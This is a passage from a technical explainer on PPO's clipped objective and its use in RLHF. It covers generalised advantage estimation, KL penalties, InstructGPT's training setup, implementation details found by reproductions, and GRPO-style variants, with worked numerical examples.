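The paper sets $c=3$. With an advantage of −2, the term then stops falling at −6, and the token loses its gradient once its ratio passes 3. This "dual clipping" therefore stops directly correcting the bad tokens whose probability has risen the most. The trained system won 2,096 of 2,100 public matches against ranked players, but the paper's ablations removed other components, so they don't show how much dual clipping contributed.

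*AsyncWebRL* (2026), a system that trains agents to use websites, adds the method to group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which keeps PPO's clipping but replaces the critic with a comparison among several responses to the same prompt. The floor is again meant to stop a single token with a very low probability under the old policy from dominating the update. *All-Quadrant Bounded Clipping GRPO* (2026) argues that PPO is less exposed to this problem than GRPO. PPO's critic gives each token its own advantage, so a useful token rarely gets a large negative one, whereas GRPO gives every token in a bad response the same negative advantage.

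### The whole algorithm

PPO alternates between generating data and training on it. One round for a language model goes like this:

1. The current model becomes the old policy. It writes a batch of responses, and the software records the probability of every token it chose.
2. The reward model scores the responses, and the critic predicts the expected reward at each token. The software combines the two into advantages, which stay fixed for the rest of the round.
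3. The software shuffles the batch, splits it into minibatches and takes one gradient step on each. One pass through the batch is an epoch, and PPO usually makes several.
4. The software discards the batch and starts again.

In the 2017 robot experiments, training ran for ten epochs on each batch of 2,048 time steps, using minibatches of 64, which makes 320 gradient steps per batch. Lambert gives a figure of one to four for language models, so the ratios have far fewer steps in which to reach the clipping limits.

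### Generalised advantage estimation

PPO computes its advantages with a method that Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, named and analysed. It starts from the critic's error at each step,

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t),$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at that step and $V$ is the critic's prediction. If the prediction rises after a token, $\delta_t$ is positive. If the critic were perfect, $\delta_t$ would be an unbiased estimate of the advantage, but real critics make mistakes. One remedy is to wait $k$ steps before consulting the critic again, which amounts to adding up $k$ consecutive errors, each discounted by $\gamma$. Generalised advantage estimation (GAE) averages the results for every $k$, with weights that shrink by a factor $\lambda$ each time. The average simplifies to

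$$\hat A_t = \sum_{l\ge0}(\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l}.$$

At $\lambda=0$ the advantage estimate is $\delta_t$, which has little noise but is biased wherever the critic is wrong. At $\lambda=1$ it is the discounted total of the rewards that followed, minus the critic's prediction. A poor critic then can't bias the policy gradient, but the estimate includes all the randomness in the rest of the response. The 2015 paper treats bias as the more serious problem because more data doesn't remove it.

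Here is a response of three tokens with a final score of 1.5 and, as usual in RLHF, no discounting ($\gamma=1$).

| Token | Critic's prediction before it | Advantage, $\lambda=0$ | Advantage, $\lambda=0.95$ | Advantage, $\lambda=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | +0.2 | +0.46 | +0.5 |
| 2 | 1.2 | −0.3 | +0.27 | +0.3 |
| 3 | 0.9 | +0.6 | +0.60 | +0.6 |

The sign of the advantage estimate determines which clipping limit applies to a token's ratio, and that sign can depend on $\lambda$. In this example, the critic's prediction fell after the second token, but the response turned out well. With $\lambda=0$, the token's advantage is negative, so training makes it less likely and the lower limit applies. With $\lambda=0.95$, the value in the 2017 experiments, the advantage is positive, so training makes the token more likely and the upper limit applies.

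The choice of $\lambda$ also matters more in long responses. With $\lambda=0.95$, the critic's prediction error at the last token enters the advantage of a token 100 places earlier with a weight of only 0.6%. The earlier token's advantage therefore depends almost entirely on whether the critic's value estimates reflect that token's effect soon after it appears.

### The critic's loss and the entropy bonus

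The full objective in the 2017 paper adds two terms:

$$\mathbb{E}_t\Big[L_t^{\text{CLIP}} - c_1\big(V_\theta(s_t)-V_t^{\text{target}}\big)^2 + c_2\,S\big[\pi_\theta\big](s_t)\Big].$$

The squared error trains the critic. In OpenAI's code, the target is the critic's earlier prediction plus the estimated advantage, so at $\lambda=1$ it is the reward that actually followed. $S$ is the entropy of the policy's distribution over the next action, $-\sum_a\pi(a)\log\pi(a)$, which is high when the policy spreads its probability over many actions. Rewarding entropy discourages the policy from settling on one action too early. The Atari experiments used $c_1=1$ and $c_2=0.01$. The comparison on robots left out the entropy bonus, and the value of $c_1$ made no difference there because the critic was a separate network.

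Both terms are outside the minimum, so the mask doesn't affect them. The same is true of a KL penalty that developers add directly to the loss. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) finds that, for a clipped objective of this kind, clipping removes a response's reward gradient but leaves the KL gradient unchanged. The penalty can therefore still change a token's probability when the token's mask is 0.

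### PPO with an adaptive KL penalty

The version of PPO that replaces clipping with a KL penalty towards the old policy maximises

$$L^{\text{KLPEN}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_t\Big[\rho_t\hat A_t - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot\mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)\Big].$$

A good fixed value of $\beta$ is hard to find, so the adaptive version sets a target divergence $d_{\text{targ}}$, measures the actual average divergence $d$ after each round, and adjusts $\beta$ for the next one:

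- if $d < d_{\text{targ}}/1.5$, it halves $\beta$;
- if $d > 1.5\,d_{\text{targ}}$, it doubles $\beta$;
- otherwise it leaves $\beta$ alone.

With a target of 0.01, the penalty weakens when the divergence is below about 0.0067 and strengthens when it is above 0.015. Each adjustment takes effect only in the next round, so the divergence can still far exceed the target after a single update. Schulman and colleagues saw this only rarely, and they found that the results didn't depend much on the values 1.5 and 2 or on the initial value of $\beta$.

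The penalty's pull back towards the old policy grows with distance, whereas clipping does nothing until a token's ratio reaches the limit.

### The 2017 experiments

Schulman and colleagues compared these objectives on seven simulated robotics tasks, including a hopping robot and a two-legged walker. They trained a small network on each task for a million time steps, with three random seeds. For each task they rescaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1, then averaged over the 21 runs.

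| Objective | Settings | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| No clipping or penalty | – | −0.39 |
| Clipping | $\epsilon$ = 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.76, **0.82**, 0.70 |
| Adaptive KL penalty | target = 0.003, 0.01, 0.03 | 0.68, **0.74**, 0.71 |
| Fixed KL penalty | $\beta$ = 0.3, 1, 3, 10 | 0.62, 0.71, **0.72**, 0.69 |

This is still the best-known evidence for a clip range of 0.2. It strongly supports having some limit, since every version with one did far better than the version without. The evidence that clipping works better than the KL penalties is weaker. The best clipped setting beat the best adaptive penalty by 0.08, but changing $\epsilon$ from 0.2 to 0.3 lowered the average score by 0.12, which put clipping behind the best setting of each penalty. The paper gives no error bars for these averages and used only three seeds per task.

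The score of −0.39 is negative because of one task, a running robot called HalfCheetah, where training without a limit ended far below the random policy. The comparison tuned $\epsilon$, $\beta$ and the KL target but kept everything else fixed, including the learning rate and the 320 steps per batch. It therefore tested the effect of removing the limit and changing nothing else, which is a harsher test of an unclipped method than measuring its performance with settings tuned for it.

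On Atari games, PPO learned quickly but didn't always have the best final performance. Over the whole of training, PPO had the highest average reward in 30 of 49 games, and ACER, a more complicated method that also reuses data, had the highest in 18. Over the last 100 episodes, ACER had the highest in 28 games and PPO in 19.

### How much came from the code?

OpenAI's implementation of PPO contained many details that the paper barely mentioned or left out. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, identified nine of them. They include rescaling the rewards, lowering the learning rate over time, starting the network from specially chosen weights, and shrinking the whole gradient whenever its length exceeds 0.5. (This last operation is called gradient clipping and has nothing to do with clipping the probability ratio.)

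Almost all of these details can be added to other algorithms, so Engstrom and colleagues tested PPO and TRPO with and without them. They also tested PPO without ratio clipping. The table shows average total reward on three simulated robots, and each average comes from at least 80 trained agents.

| Algorithm | Code-level details | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Yes | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
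| PPO | No | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO | Yes | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| TRPO | No | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| PPO without ratio clipping | Yes | 2,867 | 2,371 | 831 |

Standard PPO scores 501 points higher than standard TRPO on Walker2d, 470 higher on Hopper and 220 higher on Humanoid, but only standard PPO includes the extra implementation details. When both include them, PPO's lead shrinks to 242 points on Walker2d and 47 on Hopper, and TRPO leads by 224 on Humanoid. When neither includes them, the differences are under 100 points on every robot. Most of PPO's apparent advantage therefore came from the details, although the comparison may favor TRPO slightly because Engstrom and colleagues searched for the best combination of details for TRPO but used the ones in OpenAI's code for PPO.

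Even OpenAI's own results varied with the code. *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (ICLR Blog Track, 2022) traced the history of OpenAI's repository and found three scores for the Atari game Breakout: 275 in the original PPO paper, 114 for a 2018 revision, and 409 for the final version from 2020.

Some of PPO's implementation details don't seem to improve performance. OpenAI's code clips the critic's predictions to limit how far they move from their earlier values, but Engstrom and colleagues found no evidence that this helps. Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020) trained over 250,000 agents to test more than 50 design choices in *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, and their results suggest that clipping the critic hurts performance. PPO's code also normalises the advantages in each minibatch by subtracting their mean and dividing by their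 standard deviation. Subtracting the mean can make a small positive advantage negative and so change which clipping limit applies, but Andrychowicz and colleagues found that normalisation made little difference to performance.

Engstrom and colleagues concluded from the last row of the table that ratio clipping isn't necessary for high performance. This is reasonable for Hopper and Humanoid, where the 95% confidence intervals with and without clipping overlap. On Walker2d, removing the clip lowered the score by 425 points, about 13%, and the intervals don't overlap. They also tuned the unclipped version separately, and its best learning rates were 5 to 7.5 times lower than those with clipping. This suggests that a smaller learning rate can provide much of the clip's benefit, and that much of the failure without a limit in 2017 came from using a learning rate chosen for the clipped version.

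According to the ICLR Blog Track post's summary, PPO's clipped objective did better in the larger study, by Andrychowicz and colleagues, where it beat the plain policy gradient and three other objectives on most tasks. All of this evidence comes from small networks controlling simulated robots. Several details that mattered there, such as the choice of initial weights, have no direct counterpart when training starts from a language model that is already trained.

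## How is clipped optimisation run on human preference data?

Schulman and colleagues tested PPO on robot simulators and Atari games, which have built-in rewards. In RLHF, the reward is a network's estimate of what people would prefer, and that estimate is reliable only for text similar to the network's training data. Developers therefore penalise the policy for moving away from the SFT model when they run PPO.

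### One iteration

Training uses four models: the policy, the critic, the reference policy and the reward model. It updates the first two and keeps the others frozen. PPO needs only one thing from the old policy, the probability it gave to each token it chose. The software records these probabilities during generation, so it doesn't need to keep the old policy as a fifth model.

In *Lecture 4* of his course on RLHF, Lambert estimates that a model with 7 billion weights takes up about 14 gigabytes, so four of them take up about 56 gigabytes before counting anything else that training needs to store. But the reward model and critic can be smaller than the policy. Ouyang and colleagues used a reward model and a critic with 6 billion weights each for every InstructGPT policy, including the largest, which had 175 billion. They found that training a reward model with 175 billion weights was less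 stable and that using one would greatly increase the computation PPO requires.

In each iteration of InstructGPT's training, the policy generated 512 responses. The reference policy then computed probabilities for the same tokens, a step that plain PPO doesn't need. The software combined these with the policy's recorded probabilities and the reward model's score into a reward for every token, and used the critic's predictions to turn the rewards into advantages. It then split the responses at random into eight minibatches of 64 and took one gradient step on each, updating both the policy and the critic.

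### The reward for each token

The reward for token $t$ in a response of $T$ tokens is

$$r_t = -\beta \log\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)} + \begin{cases} R(x,y) & \text{if } t=T,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the KL penalty. A token costs reward if the old policy makes it more likely than the reference policy does, and earns a small bonus if the old policy makes it less likely. Averaged over the old policy's responses, the sum of the log-ratios is the KL divergence from the old policy to the reference policy. A KL divergence can't be negative, so the bonuses never outweigh the costs on average.

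Suppose the prompt is "What helps a sore throat?" and the policy writes "Try warm tea" followed by the end-of-text token. The reward model gives the response a score of 1, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The advantages use generalised advantage estimation with $\gamma=1$ and $\lambda=0.95$.

| Token | Probability, old policy | Probability, reference policy | Log-ratio | Reward | Critic's prediction before it | Advantage |
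|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Try | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | +0.35 |
| warm | 0.40 | 0.20 | +0.69 | −0.07 | 0.60 | +0.27 |
| tea | 0.10 | 0.20 | −0.69 | +0.07 | 0.40 | +0.56 |
| End of text | 0.90 | 0.30 | +1.10 | +0.89 | 0.95 | −0.06 |

The calculation starts at the last token and works backwards. The last token's reward is the score of 1 minus a penalty of 0.11. The critic predicted 0.95, so its error is $0.89-0.95=-0.06$, which is also the token's advantage because no token follows it. For "tea" the critic's error is $0.07+0.95-0.40=0.62$, and adding 0.95 times the next token's advantage gives an advantage of 0.56. Repeating this step gives the advantages of the other two tokens.

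Without the KL penalty, the end-of-text token would have an advantage of $1-0.95=+0.05$. The penalty makes the advantage negative because the old policy is three times as likely as the reference policy to stop there. By changing the sign of a token's advantage, the penalty can change which clipping limit applies to it.

### Two restraints with different starting points

With a clip range of 0.2, "warm" loses its gradient in this iteration once its probability passes 0.48, and "tea" loses its gradient above 0.12. These limits don't depend on the reference policy, which gives both words a probability of 0.20. Clipping therefore lets "warm" move further from the reference probability and stops "tea" well short of it, even though the penalty favours moving "tea" all the way there. In the next iteration, the limits are recalculated from the new probabilities.

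The penalty doesn't reset. If "warm" reaches a probability of 0.48, its log-ratio to the reference policy is 0.88, and the penalty is 0.09 instead of 0.07. The penalty never cuts off a token's gradient, so training can keep raising the token's probability as long as the score rises by more than the penalty.

It is possible to work out where the penalty would eventually stop training. For a given prompt, the expected score minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence is highest when

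$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The clip range doesn't appear in this formula. If one response scores 0.1 higher than another, the best policy multiplies the reference policy's odds between them by $e^{0.1/\beta}$. This factor is 2.7 at $\beta=0.1$, 7.4 at $\beta=0.05$, and about 150 at InstructGPT's $\beta=0.02$. When the penalty is this weak, how far the policy drifts in training also depends on the learning rate and the length of training.

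Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) measured the effect of $\beta$ in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* by training three policies from the same SFT model against the same reward model. The final KL divergence from the SFT model was 3.8 with $\beta=0.10$, 9.4 with $\beta=0.07$ and 19.0 with $\beta=0.05$. At 19.0, a typical summary from the trained policy is about $e^{19}$, or 180 million, times as likely under that policy as under the SFT model. If that factor is spread evenly over 48 tokens, roughly the longest summary they wanted, each token is only 1.5 times as likely. A clip range of 0.2 would allow that increase in three batches, and their main run at this model size had about 2,000 batches.

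In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023) tested ways of restraining a policy with 7 billion weights. They found the KL penalty critical for stable training over long runs, using a coefficient of 0.05. They note that Anthropic had found no significant effect, but Anthropic's coefficient was 0.001, so the results may not conflict. In another test, they replaced the old policy in the probability ratio with the reference model. Training fluctuated only in its later stages. Adding the KL penalty to this set-up made training steadier but worsened the final policy.

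### Should the penalty go in the reward or the loss?

Some developers add the KL penalty to the loss instead of the reward. According to Lambert, PPO for language models usually has it in the reward, while GRPO has it in the loss. The choice affects which formula gives a correct gradient.

Write $u=\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ for the log-ratio of a whole response. The KL divergence is the average of $u$ over the current policy's responses. Changing the weights changes both the responses and the value of $u$ for each one, so the gradient has two parts:

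$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[u] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[u\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta u\big].$$

The reference policy is frozen, so the second part, $\nabla_\theta u$, equals $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$. This averages to zero, for the same reason that subtracting a baseline doesn't bias the gradient, so the first part is the whole gradient on average. Treating $u$ as a negative reward produces that first part, while differentiating $u$ as a loss produces only the second part, which is zero-mean noise. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) derives both results for this estimator, known as K1.

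A penalty in the loss therefore needs another formula, commonly K2 or K3. The table compares all three in the earlier two-token example. The current policy gives A and B probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7, and the reference policy gives them 0.2 and 0.8. The true KL divergence is 0.0282, and its gradient with respect to the weight $z$ is 0.113.

| Estimator | Formula | Value if A | Value if B | Average value | Average gradient as a loss |
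|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | $u$ | 0.405 | −0.134 | 0.0282 | 0 |
| K2 | $u^2/2$ | 0.082 | 0.009 | 0.0309 | 0.113 |
| K3 | $e^{-u}-1+u$ | 0.072 | 0.009 | 0.0282 | 0.100 |

K1 has the right average but is very noisy, and it is negative whenever the sample is B. K3 has the same average with much less noise, so it measures the divergence well. When K3 is used as a loss, though, its gradient is slightly wrong, because it is that of the KL divergence in the other direction, from the reference policy to the current one. K2's average is slightly too high here, but its gradient is correct. These averages hold when the samples come from the current policy, which is strictly true only for the first gradient step on a batch.

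When the penalty is in the reward, it is part of the advantage, so when clipping removes a token's gradient, it removes the penalty's contribution too. A penalty in the loss still acts on clipped tokens. It also changes with each gradient step, whereas a penalty in the reward stays fixed until the next batch.

Putting the penalty in the reward helps in long responses because generalised advantage estimation passes later penalties back to earlier tokens. A token's advantage can therefore fall if it leads to text that is unlikely under the reference policy. A token-by-token penalty in the loss normally does not capture this effect. Placement also matters when the software divides advantages by their standard deviation. The division rescales a penalty in the reward along with the score but leaves a penalty in the loss unchanged, so the effective strength of $\beta$ in the loss varies from batch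 to batch.

### From GPT-2 to InstructGPT

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, used this penalised reward with PPO to train a version of GPT-2 to continue passages in a chosen style and to summarise articles. They took the KL penalty from work by Jaques and colleagues and used it to encourage varied output and to keep the policy near text that the reward model can score reliably. In the style tasks, the penalty was also part of the goal, because contractors judged only the style and the penalty had to keep the text coherent and on topic.

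Ziegler and colleagues noticed that runs with the same $\beta$ but different random seeds could end at quite different distances from the reference policy. In some experiments, they therefore adjusted $\beta$ during training to reach a target KL divergence:

$$\beta \leftarrow \beta\,(1+0.1\,e), \qquad e = \mathrm{clip}\Big(\frac{\mathrm{KL}-\mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}},\,-0.2,\,0.2\Big).$$

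Each adjustment changes $\beta$ by at most 2%, so doubling it takes about 35 adjustments. The rule resembles the adaptive penalty in the 2017 PPO paper, but that penalty measured divergence from the old policy.

Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts. They collected human comparisons in large batches instead of continuously during training, and gave the critic its own network so that its updates wouldn't damage the policy. In their ablation, policies with a separate critic clearly reached higher rewards. Ouyang and colleagues extended the approach to general instructions, and people preferred the resulting models to GPT-3.

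| | Ziegler and colleagues | Stiennon and colleagues | Ouyang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest policy (weights) | 774 million | 6.7 billion | 175 billion |
| Responses per training run | 2 million | 1 million | 256,000 |
| Responses per batch | 512 or 1,024 | 256 or 512 | 512 |
| Passes through each batch | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| $\beta$ | Fixed or adaptive | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Critic | Shares the policy's network | Separate, same size as policy | Separate, 6 billion weights |

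InstructGPT was trained on 256,000 responses in 500 batches, with a clip range of 0.2. Each batch was split into eight minibatches with one gradient step on each, making 4,000 steps in total. Clipping has no effect on the first minibatch of a batch, because every probability ratio is still 1. Each response appears in only one minibatch, so clipping can remove a token's gradient only if updates on other responses have already changed that token's probability. Ziegler and colleagues took four steps on each batch and used all of its responses every time, so clipping could also remove a token's gradient after earlier updates on that same token had pushed its probability too far.

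Ouyang and colleagues chose $\beta$ by having people rate the results. Values of 0 and 2 both led to poor ratings, and the best values were around 0.01 to 0.02.

### The pretraining mix

Early InstructGPT models did worse than GPT-3 on some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation. This is an example of an alignment tax, a loss of general ability caused by preference training. To reduce it, Ouyang and colleagues mixed ordinary language-model training into PPO, so that the full objective became

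$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[R(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big] + 27.8\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{pretraining}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(x)\big].$$

The second term raises the probability of text from GPT-3's original training data. For each minibatch, the software computed a PPO gradient and a pretraining gradient, multiplied the pretraining gradient by 27.8 and added the two. The pretraining gradient has no probability ratio or clipping. Training used eight pretraining examples for every response, which doubled the training time.

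A stronger KL penalty couldn't replace mixing in pretraining data. Using a 1.3-billion-parameter model and no pretraining data in the mix, Ouyang and colleagues raised $\beta$ as far as 2.0, a hundred times its usual value. They also tried measuring the penalty from the original GPT model instead of the SFT model. The declines on two reading tests, DROP and SQuAD, remained, and the reward model's score fell sharply. One likely reason is that the KL penalty compares the policies only on responses to the training prompts, which may be a poor guide to how the model handles other kinds of text.

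The mix also made training less sensitive to the learning rate. Without it, every run of the 1.3-billion and 6-billion-parameter models with a learning rate above $8.05\times10^{-6}$ diverged, even with clipping.

### Details that reproductions found to matter

Engineers who tried to reproduce OpenAI's results found that many small choices affected training. Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023) describes a reimplementation of the code from the 2019 paper. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) describes a reproduction of the Reddit summarisation work with models of up to 6.9 billion weights.

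The probability ratio is meaningful only if the software computes both probabilities in the same way. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, makes the ratios differ from 1 before any update, so Huang and colleagues disabled it. Sampling temperature, which controls how random the generated text is, causes a similar problem if the software applies it when generating responses but not when computing probabilities. In an informal test by Hugging Face, this mistake made the KL divergence rise faster than expected and hurt performance. Lambert warns that if the code uses stored probabilities in place of the current ones, the ratio stays near 1 and clipping never takes effect.

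OpenAI's code used the Adam optimiser, a standard algorithm for turning gradients into weight updates. Adam divides each weight's update by a measure of its recent gradients plus a small constant. Hugging Face found that the neural-network libraries PyTorch and TensorFlow apply this constant differently. With the same setting, PyTorch's effective constant is much smaller at the start of training, so its first updates are larger.

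Hugging Face measured how the Adam implementation affects clipping, using identical data, two epochs into training. OpenAI's TensorFlow code clipped only 0.46% of tokens, so more than 99% kept their gradient at this early stage, and the largest ratio was 1.23. With PyTorch's Adam, the clip fraction was 2.0% and the largest ratio was 1.81. Rewriting Adam in the TensorFlow style returned the figures to 0.52% and 1.25. The difference mattered more for a larger model, where the KL divergence from the reference policy reached 17.5 in one run with a target of 6.

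Doubling every reward-model score has the same effect on the balance between score and penalty as halving the penalty coefficient $\beta$. Huang and colleagues found that the standard deviation of the scores was 1.36 for their 2.8-billion-parameter reward model and 1.91 for their 6.9-billion-parameter one. The same $\beta$ of 0.05 was therefore about 40% stronger, relative to the spread of scores, for the smaller model. Ziegler and colleagues avoided such differences by rescaling scores to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on the reference policy's responses, while Stiennon and colleagues set only the mean.

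Rescaling the rewards again during PPO has mixed results. Huang and colleagues found that it led to shorter summaries, which an AI judge preferred less often. Zheng and colleagues found that dividing rewards by their running standard deviation made little difference. Normalising rewards and cutting off extreme values kept training stable for a while, but the policy drifted towards repetitive patterns in longer runs.

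In the sore-throat example, normalising the advantages would subtract their mean of 0.28, making the advantage of "warm" slightly negative. Zheng and colleagues found that limiting extreme advantages had much the same effect as limiting extreme rewards, and they recommend limiting the rewards.

Stiennon and colleagues started the critic as a copy of the reward model, as did Ouyang and colleagues. The copy is an imperfect starting point because reward models are trained to score only the end of a response. Huang and colleagues found that the reward model's output at earlier tokens was almost always negative. In one example, it was −4.87 at the first token and 0.65 at the last. A critic starting with these values will badly underestimate the reward in the middle of a response, which distorts the first advantage estimates.

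Zheng and colleagues compared a critic copied from the reward model with one copied from the SFT model and found that training converged to similar results. Training the critic alone before starting PPO helped because it made the first advantage estimates more accurate.

The reproductions also kept OpenAI's clip on the critic's predictions. If the clip range is 0.2 and the critic earlier predicted 0.4 for a token whose target is 1.0, the critic gets no further gradient from that token once its prediction passes 0.6. The range is in units of reward, so rescaling the rewards changes how tight this limit is. Clipping the critic showed no benefit in the robot experiments, and these reproductions don't establish one for language models.

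A response truncated at the length limit has no end-of-text token, and the reward model was not trained to score such responses. Huang and colleagues give them a fixed score of −1, which also encourages the policy to finish within the limit. They suspect Stiennon and colleagues did the same. Ziegler and colleagues had earlier given the same score to continuations without a full stop in the right place.

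A score of −1 penalises a truncated response only if ordinary responses score higher. Huang and colleagues show a complete summary from an SFT model that their largest reward model scores at −3.4, so on that scale a truncated response would do better. They also warn against using the end-of-text token to pad short responses to a common length. The training code ignores padding, so the model would never learn to produce the token and would often keep writing until the length limit.

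## How do GRPO and later variants change the clipping?

Many of PPO's successors for language models drop the critic, and several also change the clipping rule. The two changes are independent, but papers often introduce both at once, so readers can easily credit one with the effect of the other.

### Estimating the advantage from a group

Researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a project to improve the mathematical reasoning of a model with 7 billion weights. For each prompt, the old policy writes a group of $G$ responses, and each response is compared with the group:

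$$\hat A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}.$$

Every token in response $i$ gets the advantage $\hat A_i$. The rest is PPO's clipped objective, averaged over the tokens in each response and then over the group:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^G\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t}\min\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat A_i,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\hat A_i\big)\Big],$$

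where $|y_i|$ is the number of tokens in the response. GRPO also subtracts a KL penalty towards the reference policy in the loss.

Suppose the reward model scores four responses to one prompt at 1.7, 1.1, 0.9 and 0.3. The mean is 1.0 and the standard deviation is 0.5.

| Response | Reward | GRPO | Mean subtracted only | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.7 | +1.4 | +0.7 | +0.93 |
| B | 1.1 | +0.2 | +0.1 | +0.13 |
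| C | 0.9 | −0.2 | −0.1 | −0.13 |
| D | 0.3 | −1.4 | −0.7 | −0.93 |

With a critic, both clipping limits can apply within one response, as in the sore-throat example. Under GRPO, the same limit applies to every token in a response. With a clip range of 0.2, that limit is 1.2 for responses A and B and 0.8 for C and D.

The last column shows REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), which *Back to Basics* (2024) applied to RLHF. The baseline for each response is the average reward of the others, so the advantage of A is $1.7-(1.1+0.9+0.3)/3=0.93$. RLOO itself has no clipping, but its advantages can be used in a clipped objective.

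Unlike RLOO's baseline, GRPO's group mean includes the response's own reward, which breaks the condition for an unbiased baseline. The effect is slight and shrinks the step without changing its direction, because subtracting the full mean gives exactly $(G-1)/G$ times the leave-one-out advantage. This factor is 3/4 in a group of four and 63/64 in DeepSeekMath's groups of 64.

Dividing by the standard deviation has a larger effect. If the four scores were 1.07, 1.01, 0.99 and 0.93, the standard deviation would be 0.05 and GRPO's advantages would be the same as in the table, while the leave-one-out advantages would be a tenth as large. For a reward model trained on human comparisons, the table's gap of 1.4 between the best and worst responses implies an 80% chance that a person prefers the best one, while a gap of 0.14 implies 53%. GRPO assigns the same advantages in both cases, even though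 the predicted preference in the second is nearly even.

DeepSeekMath made only one update on each batch, so clipping had no effect, and GRPO's first success is not evidence for or against the clipping rule. It also isn't evidence about human preferences, because the reward model was trained on labels from a rule that checked answers.

### Two corrections to GRPO's averages

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) traced two distortions to GRPO's divisions by response length and by the standard deviation of a question's rewards. When a bad response has an advantage of −1, dividing by length gives each token a push of −0.01 if the response has 100 tokens, but only −0.001 if it has 1,000. Training therefore discourages long bad responses less than short ones, and responses grow longer for reasons unrelated to better reasoning. Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions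 that the model almost always or almost never answers correctly, because their rewards vary least.

The paper's correction, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO done right"), divides by a constant instead of the response length and no longer divides by the standard deviation. The resulting advantages are those in the table's "mean subtracted only" column. In tests on mathematics with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, Dr. GRPO stopped responses from lengthening after the reward had levelled off, and it made incorrect answers much shorter while preserving reasoning performance. All five open-source PPO implementations that the researchers examined had the same length problem, because they also divided by response length, although PPO's formula doesn't call for it.

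The difficulty bias is smaller and less clearly a fault. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) simulated training on 6,000 prompts, each with a one-parameter policy, using groups of eight. Prompts with a measured success rate below 10% or above 90% contributed 17.0% of the total gradient under GRPO and 14.3% under Dr. GRPO. The extra weight helped with difficult prompts, and GRPO raised the hardest quarter to an average success rate of 0.99. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) adds that Dr. GRPO's lower bias comes with noisier gradients.

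Both versions keep some bias. If all responses in a group are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero, so the model learns only from mixed groups. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) shows that this selection makes GRPO undervalue correct answers to hard questions, and that dividing by the standard deviation rescales the error without removing it. For example, suppose a model solves a problem 10% of the time. A correct answer should have an advantage of $1-0.1=0.9$ before dividing by the standard deviation. In a group of four with a correct answer, the mean reward is at least 0.25, so the estimated advantage is at most 0.75. In RLHF, scores from a preference model almost never tie, so whole groups rarely drop out this way.

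### The case for keeping a critic

Group methods need many responses to each prompt, whereas a good critic could estimate an advantage for each token from a single response. Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, argue that critics have performed badly in language-model training because of fixable details in the training setup.

The first experiments used a deliberately easy test of 1,460 mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model could already solve, so a sound method should reach nearly 100%. Standard PPO's reward rose and then collapsed. Replacing ratio clipping with DPPO, which limits the change in a token's absolute probability, made training stable, but only with $\lambda=1$ in generalised advantage estimation, so that errors in the critic couldn't bias the advantages. The next experiments deliberately set $\lambda=0.99$, which made training unstable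 again, to find changes to the critic that would restore stability.

BPCO keeps the critic's predictions inside the known range of rewards, because an ordinary critic sometimes predicted values outside it. It trains the critic on the final reward rather than on a target based partly on the critic's own earlier predictions. It also does not normalise advantages across each batch. As a policy approaches its best performance, real advantages shrink towards zero, and dividing them by their standard deviation scales the remaining noise back up.

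The last change adapts $\lambda$ to the length $L$ of the response:

$$\lambda = 1-\frac{1}{\alpha L}, \qquad \alpha=0.4.$$

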